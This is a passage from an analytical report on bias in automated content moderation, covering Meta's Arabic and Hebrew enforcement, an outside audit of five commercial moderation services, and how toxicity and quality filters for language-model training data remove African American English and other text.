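One group can also have more wrongful removals per user than another without having a higher false positive rate. Suppose that during a conflict each Arabic speaker writes 30 harmless posts and each Hebrew speaker writes 10, and that Meta wrongly removes 2% of them in both languages. For every 1,000 speakers of each language, Meta would wrongly remove 600 Arabic posts and 200 Hebrew posts. Arabic speakers would suffer three times as many wrongful removals, even though a harmless post is equally likely to be removed in either language.

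BSR "did not identify intentional bias" at Meta as a whole or among individual employees, and it found no evidence of racial, ethnic, national or religious animus in the teams in charge. It did identify unintentional bias, meaning that neutral-looking policies and processes affected some people differently. BSR was confident that Meta's policies and practices had different effects on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. It was less sure about the moderation systems, saying only that the contrast between Arabic and Hebrew "may have resulted in unintentional bias". BSR relied on information from Meta, its client, and warned readers not to treat the review as an audit.

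In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but accused Meta of "constant and deliberate actions" to censor Palestinians. Marwa Fatafta of the digital-rights group Access Now called the censorship "fundamentally biased" and presented the review as proof. The review supports the charge that treatment was unequal, but not that it was deliberately so.

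Still, a company can know about an unequal effect and be slow to fix it without any animus, a case that BSR's two categories of bias don't capture well. According to one of Haugen's documents, from before the conflict, Facebook was already "incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic". Facebook told the Associated Press that it had spent two years recruiting more staff who knew local dialects, and that it had more work to do in Arabic.

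### The leaked 77% figure

In a 2026 post, EFF writes that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, a figure that comes from the same leak. MPR News gives the same percentage but attributes the errors to human moderators, saying they flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content. In another post, EFF traces the figure to a 2020 document on moderation in the Middle East and North Africa and again attributes the errors to algorithms.

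The accounts disagree about whether people or software made the mistakes, and none of them makes clear what the 77% is a percentage of. Probably 77% of the posts flagged as terrorist content were harmless, which would mean a precision of 23%. Because terrorist content is rare, precision could be that low even if Facebook flagged well under 1% of harmless posts. The 77% is much less likely to be the false positive rate, because Facebook would then have been flagging more than three quarters of all harmless posts in its third most common language.

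The figure is a sign of serious problems with Arabic moderation, but it doesn't measure the disparity of May 2021. It predates the conflict, concerns terrorist content rather than hostile speech, and has no Hebrew figure to compare it with. The leaked documents also show that Facebook had erred in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. That share isn't a general error rate, because people are more likely to appeal removals they believe were wrong.

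Outsiders who study deleted posts face a similar limit. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 deleted Arabic posts and had ten Arab annotators judge each one by Facebook's rules and by their own opinion. A sample like this can help identify wrongful removals, but it can't provide a false positive rate because it leaves out the harmless posts that stayed up.

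### Repairs from 2021 to 2025

After the conflict, Meta (2022) launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. In its reply to BSR's 21 recommendations, Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten in full and four in part, promised to assess six, and declined one. It added that the reply was not an admission of any of BSR's findings. Meta also cautioned that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages, because training them takes large amounts of text.

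BSR recommended that Meta consider a dialect-specific classifier for Arabic. Meta began experimenting with a classifier that identifies a post's dialect, to help send the post to a reviewer who understands it. Those reviewers should produce better labels for training later versions of the hostile speech classifier, although identifying dialects would not directly change its scores.

Checking whether the repairs worked would require comparable measurements in Arabic and Hebrew. Paul (2024, *Israel/OPT*) reported for the Guardian that Meta's internal documents contained no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew, although Meta had a system for evaluating its Arabic moderation. Meta replied that it had "multiple systems in place" to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors.

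Without the same measure in both languages, Meta can't show whether the gap has closed. Precision also wouldn't reveal missed abuse, which had been the main problem in Hebrew. Paul's article also relays a weaker criticism, that measuring the two languages differently could lead to over-enforcement in Arabic, but measuring precision in Arabic could just as well help Meta find wrongful removals.

The internal documents also showed that Meta's policies required moderators to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but allowed "boycott Arab stores". A classifier could therefore apply these policies perfectly and still protect Arabs less.

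In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that it says it was following before the review. In November 2024, it launched a system that sends posts to the moderators most likely to understand their Arabic dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update contains no error rates from before or after the launch.

Meta also decided not to track hate speech by the group targeted, citing limited resources. BSR had recommended such tracking after finding that Meta could not tell whether antisemitic content had increased in May 2021. Without this tracking, Meta will struggle to tell whether its systems miss more abuse of one group than of another.

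### Newer AI moderation in 2026

In March 2026 Meta began moving to newer AI systems. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would rely less on contractors and more on tools built on large language models. According to heise online, Meta wants AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year.

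These models could understand Arabic dialects better than the older classifiers because they learn from far more text. But according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta also trains them on reviewers' past decisions. If some of those decisions predate the dialect routing of November 2024, the new models could learn the old mistakes. Dialect routing will also help less if few reviewers remain to receive the posts.

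In November 2026, the Guardian reported the staff complaints about errors outside English. Outside monitors had also noticed more restrictions. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The count doesn't show how many takedowns were mistakes, and it may have grown partly because more people reported cases to the group.

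Meta responded that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people. That figure is an average from its latest tests, in which the systems also found 10% more violations. In the statement that Harrison Dupré quotes, the company also called claims of politically motivated enforcement baseless and pointed out that users can appeal.

Meta did not break the 13% down by language, so the figure doesn't resolve the staff's concern. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes equally often in every language, and 90% of decisions concern major languages. If the new systems make 20% fewer mistakes than the reviewers in those languages and 50% more in all the others, they still make 13% fewer overall. Researchers can test public guard models in Arabic but don't have that access to Meta's moderation models, and the European Union requires accuracy to be reported by language only for its official languages.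 Making fewer mistakes than human reviewers may also be a low standard for Palestinian Arabic, since many of those reviewers may not have understood the dialect.

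## An outside audit of five commercial moderation services

Unlike Meta, several companies sell access to classifiers that anyone can query. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five of these services between March and August 2024. The audit was black-box because the providers kept most of their training data secret.

### Five services, four datasets

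The services were Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. The auditors took their test texts from four public datasets that already had labels:

- **Civil Comments:** 50,000 forum comments published by Jigsaw, averaging 48 words, with mostly explicit abuse.
- **HateXplain:** 14,000 short posts, also with mostly explicit abuse.
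- **SBIC (Social Bias Inference Corpus):** 33,000 texts with many stereotypes and implied insults.
- **ToxiGen:** 7,800 sentences, many of them machine-written, with hate that mostly avoids slurs.

SBIC and ToxiGen test the detection of implicit hate, which is expressed through stereotypes, irony or insinuation. One ToxiGen sentence ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin without naming a group.

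The services return separate scores for categories such as insult, threat and profanity. For each dataset, the auditors picked the categories that best matched its labels and used the highest score among them. Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 7.5% / 8.1% |
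| Google | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 58.4% / 1.8% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 20.4% / 28.1% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% / 33.2% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 17.1% / 25.6% |
| Perspective | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 3.3% / 20.9% |

Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen sentences but flagged almost none of the harmless ones. Google's service flagged 39.1% of the harmless ToxiGen sentences and more than half of the harmless texts in every other dataset.

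Much of Perspective's failure on ToxiGen came from the threshold. Its AUC there was 82.9%, better than Amazon's 79.2%, so it ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones fairly well but scored most of the hateful ones below the cut-off. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 52.2%, barely better than chance, so no choice of threshold could have made it perform well.

The figures for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen contain a mistake. With half the sentences hateful, error rates of 5.6% and 33.2% imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the published accuracy is 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer), an earlier version of the audit, gives a false negative rate of 56.0%, which fits the published accuracy much better. OpenAI's service may therefore have missed more implicit hate than the table shows.

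### Error rates by group

The auditors then compared results for texts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino and Muslim people, women, LGBTQIA+ people and disabled people. The services were generally most accurate on texts about women. They tended to over-flag texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people, and most often missed hate aimed at disabled people. The services, especially Microsoft's, also gave Asian and Latino people weaker protection.

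Google's service had the opposite problem, flagging harmless sentences about disabled people and, even more clearly, about Jewish people. Its highest false positive rate for any group on ToxiGen was 99%. Of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them hateful, it flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

A classifier may fail to flag hate that it can recognise. The auditors calculated a version of AUC for each group by mixing the group's texts with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's service scored 93% for disabled people, its best result, and 82% for women, its worst. Google's service scored 41% for disabled people, which is worse than guessing.

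Comparing error rates in this way assumes that the labels are right and that every group's examples are equally hard. If a dataset had more borderline sentences about disabled people than about women, even a fair classifier would make more mistakes on the sentences about disabled people.

### Swapping one word

The auditors could avoid comparing unlike examples by changing only the identity term in a sentence. They scored the sentence, replaced the term with one for a dominant group, scored it again and subtracted:

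difference = score with the dominant group's term − score with the marginalised group's term

In the audit's illustration, which averages the scores of all the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The difference, 0.36 − 0.42 = −0.06, is negative because "Muslim" raised the score. A site with a threshold of 0.40 would hide the first sentence and keep the second.

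Hartmann and colleagues used 34 pairs of terms and averaged the score differences over 25,738 sentence pairs built from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. LGBTQIA+ terms had the strongest negative result, which appeared with every service and in both sets of sentences. "Gay" averaged −0.24, compared with −0.05 for "LGBTQ+". With a gap of 0.24, a sentence that scores 0.35 when it is about straight people would score 0.59 when it is about gay people.

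The differences were mostly larger in harmless sentences, because hateful sentences already score near the top of the scale and an identity term can raise their scores only a little. Amazon's service had the strongest negative results for Muslim and Jewish terms, though these disappeared in hateful sentences. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall.

A swap assumes that both sentences mean the same thing apart from the group. This is reasonable for "Being Muslim is fun" but not for some sentences from HateXplain. One claimed that Jews run the government. Replacing "Jews" with "Christians" removes the antisemitic conspiracy theory, so a lower score would be correct.

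More of the auditors' examples show that the choice of comparison term also matters. Each score is for the sentence "Being … is fun".

| Marginalised term | Score | Dominant term | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.31 | Straight | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Black | 0.31 | White | 0.33 | +0.02 |
| Latinx | 0.24 | White | 0.33 | +0.09 |
| Asian | 0.21 | White | 0.33 | +0.12 |

"Black" and "LGBTQIA+" have the same score, but only "LGBTQIA+" appears to be at a disadvantage, because "White" scores higher than "Straight". The small bias that the auditors found against Black people and the apparent advantage for Latino and Asian people may therefore partly reflect high scores for the word "white".

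The swaps reveal almost nothing about disabled people. The templates contained none of the auditors' disability terms, and HateXplain supplied only 31 pairs.

### Dividing a score among the words

A swap tests only the words an auditor thinks to swap. To find other words that caused errors, the auditors used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players according to what each contributes. Here the players are the words in a sentence and the payoff is the score.

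The method replaces some of the words with a placeholder and measures how much the score changes when one of them is restored. Suppose the invented headline "Gay weddings" scores 0.10 with both words hidden, 0.50 with only "gay" visible, 0.20 with only "weddings" visible, and 0.70 with both visible. Revealing "gay" first adds 0.40 and revealing it second adds 0.50, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Revealing "weddings" first adds 0.10 and revealing it second adds 0.20, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.60, which is the full rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

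For a sentence of n words, the value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs through every possible set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in the set, and f(S) is the score when only those words are visible. An 18-word sentence, the average length in ToxiGen, has 262,144 possible combinations of visible and hidden words. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Even so, the auditors needed more than a million queries, and two weeks of continuous requests for the slower services.

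The auditors analysed only the misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain. Among the words that contributed most to false positives were "gay", "muslim" and "jews" for OpenAI's service and "queer" and "black" for Perspective. For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 clusters of similar words were identity terms. In the hateful ToxiGen sentences that the services missed, pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the scores.

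Shapley values are reliable only if a classifier's response to a sentence full of placeholders shows how it handles the whole sentence, which is doubtful for services built to score ordinary writing. Because the auditors left out correctly classified texts, the lists don't show how often "gay" also helped a service recognise real abuse.

### Counter-speech and implicit hate

Two of the auditors also read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type of mistake. Counter-speech, which opposes hate and often quotes it, accounted for 6% to 9% of each service's false positives. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 6% of Perspective's false positives and 27% of Microsoft's. Implicit hate was the first or second most common category of false negatives for every service, at 19% to 28%.

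These percentages describe the mix of errors, not how often each kind of text causes one. If a dataset contains little counter-speech, a service could flag all of it and counter-speech would still be a small share of the false positives. The readers also saw each word's Shapley value while sorting, which may have influenced their choice of category.

Reliance on identity terms could explain both kinds of error. A service that gives heavy weight to the word "gay" will flag a harmless sentence containing it and miss a coded insult without it. Hartmann and colleagues report both errors for LGBTQIA+ people.

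### Seven systems and 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, varied the group named in a sentence on a much larger scale. They built hateful sentences from interchangeable parts, so that each of 125 groups appeared in the same 7,668 sentences. They compared Perspective, OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, and four general language models that are now several generations old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

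The systems often disagreed. Sentences about "woke people" scored an average of 0.94 on Mistral's moderation service and 0.42 on OpenAI's. Average scores for sentences about Christians ranged from 0.59 on Perspective to 0.97 on Mistral's.

The researchers asked the four language models to score each text and decide whether to flag it. For each group, they used logistic regression to estimate a threshold, the score above which a model was more likely than not to flag the text. Mistral Large's threshold was about 0.4 for sentences about Christians, about 0.5 for sentences about Asians, and above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs. It would therefore usually flag a sentence about Christians that it scored at 0.45, but not a sentence about Asians with the same score. The other language models' thresholds also varied by group.

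The OpenAI and Mistral moderation services had fixed cut-offs of about 0.40 and 0.63, but their scores varied with the group a sentence was about. OpenAI's service gave the same hateful sentences an average score of 0.81 when they were about Christians, roughly twice the average for "woke people".

A model can have a low tipping point without over-flagging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had tipping points near zero for the most severe anti-Black slur because they flagged nearly every sentence containing it, and the researchers had written those sentences to be hateful. These estimates are also imprecise because so few sentences went unflagged.

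Hateful sentences scored 0.82 on average for sexual orientation, 0.79 for race, 0.72 for disability and 0.58 for class. Five of the eight terms for sexual orientation were slurs, which raise scores by themselves, so the lower average for disability doesn't necessarily mean that disabled people get less protection.

The researchers also tested friendly sentences. Those without slurs received average scores of about 0.1 from Perspective and Mistral's moderation service, and below 0.02 from most of the other systems. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes discuss this under false positives, though many platforms would want to remove such praise.

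The study measures disagreement between the systems better than it measures their errors, because nobody rated the sentences. The researchers are now comparing the systems' results with human judgements, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

### From the scores to the training data

Hartmann and colleagues attribute the high scores for "gay" to skewed training labels, and the low scores for Latino and Asian terms to a shortage of hateful examples. The first explanation fits what Dixon and colleagues found in Jigsaw's data.

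One provider, OpenAI, partly agrees. It acknowledges in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) that its models may be biased towards some demographic groups because such bias is common in training data. To reduce this bias, OpenAI generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and labelled them hateful when the subject was a group and safe when it was an object such as a "black blanket". Adding 69,000 examples to an earlier model's training data raised the model's average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

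OpenAI says that this reduced the bias to some degree, but the gain in precision doesn't measure by how much. As OpenAI describes the templates, the sentences that named a group were the hateful ones. Dixon and colleagues had instead added harmless text about groups, which more directly teaches a classifier that "gay" can appear in an ordinary sentence.

Other causes could produce the same scores. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, Azure Content Moderator had a built-in list of terms. A word on such a list might trigger a flag regardless of the training data.

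Google's extreme false positive rates may have come partly from the audit. Google's service scores 16 categories, including religion, health, finance and politics, which are topics rather than harms. The auditors list all 16 in an appendix but don't make clear which they used for each dataset. If the religion score counted, a harmless sentence about Judaism could be flagged for its topic. This would explain why swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" had little effect on Google's scores, and why "tax", "weapon" and "mormon" contributed so much to its false positives. The auditors report that the high rates persisted when they changed the categories, so this explanation remains a guess. But Hartmann and colleagues wrote in *Watching the Watchers* that they could not entirely rule out an error of their own.

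The test sets were also skewed. Perspective's AUC was 97.2% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had published, and between 70.2% and 82.9% on the other three datasets. Amazon's AUC followed a similar pattern, and *Watching the Watchers* suggests that Amazon had probably trained its service on Jigsaw's data. In their later paper on Perspective's closure, Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's agreement with labels made under Jigsaw's scheme shows only that it learned the scheme, not that the scheme measures toxicity well.

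Words such as "loser" and "coward" contributed to Perspective's false positives on HateXplain. Perspective was built to detect rudeness, but a rude post that isn't hateful counts as an error in the audit even if Perspective scored it as Jigsaw intended.

ToxiGen's labels were also less reliable. When the auditors read samples of the errors, they disagreed with its labels, or were unsure, more often than with HateXplain's. Across both datasets, they judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful and 12% of OpenAI's supposed misses to be harmless. Perspective's 75.4% false negative rate on ToxiGen is therefore a poor estimate of how much implicit hate it misses on a real forum. But Perspective also missed 55.0% of the hateful texts in SBIC, which people wrote, so machine-written text can't fully explain its misses.

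The audit is good evidence that the services relied on identity terms, because the swaps and the Shapley values both support that conclusion. The evidence that skewed training data caused this reliance is weaker, and only the providers could test it properly.

### Retired and replaced services

At least three of the five services have since closed or are about to. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit began, and will retire it on 15 March 2027. Its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, has no built-in term list. Perspective will close at the end of 2026.

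According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down its text-moderation models on 27 October 2025 and recommends omni-moderation, the model that Fasching and Lelkes tested. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports a 42% improvement on an internal test in 40 languages, but that figure doesn't show whether the gap between "gay" and "straight" has narrowed. An auditor could run the same swaps on the new model and compare the results with those from 2024, but can no longer test new sentences on the old one.

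## Filters that choose the text language models learn from

Some tools that moderate comments are also used to filter pretraining data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reports that Google's researchers used one of them, Perspective, in training the Gopher and Gemini models. If such a filter is harsher on one group, the model learns from less writing by or about that group.

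### Where filters get their standards

A word blocklist removes every page or sentence that contains a listed word. A toxicity classifier removes text that scores above a threshold. A quality classifier keeps text that resembles examples its developers consider good. Stranisci and Hardmeier found all three kinds of filter in a survey of 55 technical reports on English language models. The standards these filters apply often come from material made for another purpose.

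| Filter | Source of its idea of good or bad text |
|---|---|
| Blocklist of the C4 corpus | Words that a search engine should not suggest |
| Hatebase word list | Crowdsourced hate terms, narrowed down for the Davidson Twitter dataset |
| Toxicity classifier of the Dolma corpus | Comments labelled for Jigsaw |
| HateBERT, a toxicity classifier | Posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse |
| GPT-3's quality classifier | Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted |
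| Quality classifier of the FineWeb-Edu corpus | Ratings of educational value by the language model Llama 3 |

These standards disagree considerably. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several filters on web sentences that named people. Profanity-check, another popular tool, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. The harmless phrase "married to" was one of the five most common matches for the Hatebase list. A quality classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but kept 90.5% of those that the blocklists or toxicity classifiers had flagged, so text can be well written without being harmless.

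### Jigsaw's comments and the Dolma corpus

Dolma is an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To filter it, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained two small classifiers on Jigsaw's public collection of Wikipedia comments, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise "NSFW" content. They ran both on every sentence from the web pages and deleted any that scored above a threshold.

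The researchers tried a threshold of 0.4, which removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and one of 0.0004, which removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Small language models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on benchmarks such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The researchers still chose 0.4 because they needed enough text, but they planned to filter more strictly in future versions. A benchmark like HellaSwag would be unlikely to show that a model had become worse at understanding African American English.

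Quarrels between Wikipedia editors therefore influenced which web pages a language model learned from years later. Dolma's developers documented that their filter was trained on Jigsaw's data. The filter may also have inherited errors from that data, since toxic-bert, which learned from the same comments, scored AAE tweets as more toxic than other tweets in Ghimire's test. Soldaini and colleagues warn that existing toxicity classifiers discriminate against minority groups. They also assessed their own classifier on several dialects of English, which Stranisci and Hardmeier describe as a notable exception among developers.

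According to Soldaini and colleagues, OpenAI similarly reused its own moderation methods, filtering GPT-4's training data with word lists and with classifiers that followed the approach of Markov and colleagues.

Dolma also includes C4, an older corpus whose pages had already passed a blocklist. Dolma's developers then ran those pages through the Jigsaw-trained classifiers.

### C4 and a list made for search suggestions

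Google researchers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They deleted every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions, where omitting "sex" does little harm. Deleting every page that contains the word also removes sex education and much of medicine from the corpus.

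Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 8% of pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). Deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and surviving pages about 430. The blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word, and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

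The researchers sorted 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

Among pages that mentioned one of the identity terms counted, those with terms for sexual orientation were the most likely to be deleted. A reading of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. These shares are substantial, but most of the pages did contain the kind of material the list was meant to catch, so the high removal rate partly reflects how often these words appear in pornography. With such a small sample, either percentage could easily be off by ten points.

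Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with the same model the Twitter studies used. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classed as AAE and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. The model classed 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus as AAE.

The immediate cause of these deletions is clearer than in most of the earlier cases. C4's filtering rule is public and simple, so anyone can find out why a page is missing without retraining a model. It is much less certain which pages were really in AAE.

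### Checking the dialect detector

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with the same dialect model, then asked speakers of African American English (AAE) to check the model's results.

| | Without the blocklist | With the blocklist | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 395 million | 365 million | −8% |
| Pages detected as AAE | 447,032 | 280,604 | −37% |

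By this count, the blocklist removed text detected as AAE at almost five times the average rate. Three native speakers with backgrounds in linguistics or computational linguistics judged 1,054 texts from versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. But they often found no AAE in the texts that the model had picked out.

| Model's probability of AAE | Pages in C4 | Share of judged texts with AAE features |
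|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

If these shares hold for every page in each band, about 25,000 of the 60,000 pages (42%) contain AAE. The speakers did not check the other 220,000 detected pages, where the model gave AAE a probability below 0.5 but higher than that of any other variety.

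The model was least reliable when it was most confident. Many of the texts it misclassified were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Because the model classifies text by its vocabulary, it can mistake a page of rappers' names for AAE even though the page has no grammatical structure.

False detections make the 37% estimate wrong only if the share of pages that are really AAE differs between the deleted pages and the surviving ones. If 42% of the detected pages were really AAE both before and after filtering, the number of real AAE pages would also have fallen by 37%. But Deas and colleagues found that AAE was more common among the deleted texts. If, for example, 60% of the deleted pages and 40% of the surviving pages were really AAE, the blocklist would have removed about 100,000 of 212,000 real AAE pages, or 47%.

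AAE that the model failed to detect could instead make the estimate too high. The model may more easily recognise AAE that contains swearing or slurs, which the blocklist also targets. It might miss a church newsletter written in AAE, which the blocklist would probably keep. The true loss could therefore be well above or below 37%, although it would be surprising if AAE had fared no worse than other English. Deas and colleagues also used a separate tool to look for 17 grammatical features of AAE, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and found that all of them were less frequent after filtering. This supports the finding, but the tool searched only pages that the dialect model had given some probability of AAE.

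The AAE that remains after filtering is often a poor example of how people speak. The judges thought 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts, such as a post with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the detected pages shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. A language model trained on C4 would therefore learn some of its AAE from advertisements and songs.

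### Sixteen newer filters

Deas and colleagues measured the share of documents with detected AAE in 12 open corpora and found that it was very low in all of them. The share was highest in RedPajama-v2, at 0.18%, and was 0.12% in Dolma. It was about 0.03% in FineWeb but 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the version selected for educational value, which is roughly a thirtieth as much. That drop is far larger than the one caused by C4's blocklist. Some of the drop may be justified, since a classifier looking for educational text should discard a list of rappers' names.

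The researchers then tested 16 filters on RedPajama-v2, using equal numbers of texts that the dialect model had confidently classed as AAE and as white-aligned English. Thirteen filters rated the AAE texts as less worth keeping, on average. This result has a serious weakness. The model had given each AAE text a probability of at least 0.8, and native speakers had found AAE features in less than a third of the C4 texts in that range. If the model was no more accurate on RedPajama-v2, most of the texts it classed as AAE in this test were not AAE. The test also compared average scores, which don't show how many texts each filter would remove at its usual threshold.

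A second test used transcripts of conversations between AAE speakers, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the conversations most, and 12 favoured the tweets over the lyrics. These texts are better examples of AAE than web pages full of keywords, but the test had no conversations, songs or tweets in other varieties of English for comparison. It shows that filters treat kinds of AAE differently, but it does not show that they penalise the dialect. The evidence against the newer filters is therefore weaker than the evidence against C4's blocklist.

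### Flag rates among flagged sentences

Stranisci and colleagues compared four filters and three guard models on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of the world. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
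| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

The rates in the last column cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the high rate for Central America does not mean that C4's blocklist removes almost everything on the web about the region.

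An invented example shows how such rates can mislead. Suppose a web crawl contains 10,000 sentences about each of two regions. For region A, the blocklist flags 100 sentences and the other filters flag one more. For region B, the blocklist flags 400 and the other filters flag 600 more. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is 99% for region A and 40% for region B. Among all sentences, the order reverses, with rates of 1% for region A and 4% for region B.

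Flagging rates are much lower in ordinary text. When Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the C4 blocklist to web sentences that named people, it removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. In the later study, among sentences that filters had flagged, the blocklist accounted for 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of sentences about men. Both studies found a higher rate for women, which makes that finding more credible, but the rates in the later study were about 15 times higher or more. The guard models also flagged only about 1.5% to 4.2% of the sentences that no filter had flagged.

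The selection also affects the comparison between groups. Most sentences about transgender people were in the sample because they contained a word on C4's largely sexual blocklist, compared with fewer than half of those about cisgender people. The guard models may have flagged the sentences about transgender people more often because they contained more sexual text. Dolma's classifier did not flag transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, so this test gives no sign that it inherited that bias from Jigsaw's comments.

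Another concern is that Stranisci and colleagues don't publish the number of sentences for each region. They give a total of 9,975 for 17 regions and analyse regions with at least 50. The 0.2% rate for Central America is possible only with at least 400 sentences, but the percentages for Eastern Europe would fit a group of just 63.

Even several hundred sentences may come from a few websites. If one pornographic site repeats "Mexican" in hundreds of video titles, those sentences are close to a single observation. (The United Nations counts Mexico as part of Central America.) The published margins of error for the flag rates are calculated as if every sentence were independent. Three different systems had flag rates of 96% to 99%, so it is reasonable to suspect this kind of repetition.

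The two raters were undergraduate linguistics students interning with the research team. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.46).

The students also had to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of losing it, which is a different task from applying a guard model's policy. They wanted to keep a description of how warts are examined, and Dolma's classifier looks simply wrong to have flagged it. But they also gave the visibility of sex workers as a reason to keep an advertisement for "call girls". A guard model that flags such an advertisement may be applying its policy correctly.

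### Filters for images and captions

Developers also filter the pairs of pictures and captions that image generators learn from. A common method uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns the picture and the caption into two vectors, or lists of numbers. The filter keeps a pair if its vectors point in similar enough directions. It is meant to improve quality rather than safety, by removing pairs whose captions don't describe their pictures.

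Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied the method to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a benchmark for building such datasets, and used DataComp's threshold of keeping the top 30%. In a sample, 48% of English captions passed the filter, compared with about 20% of captions in other languages. Filtering therefore raised the English share of the sample from 35.5% to about 57%.

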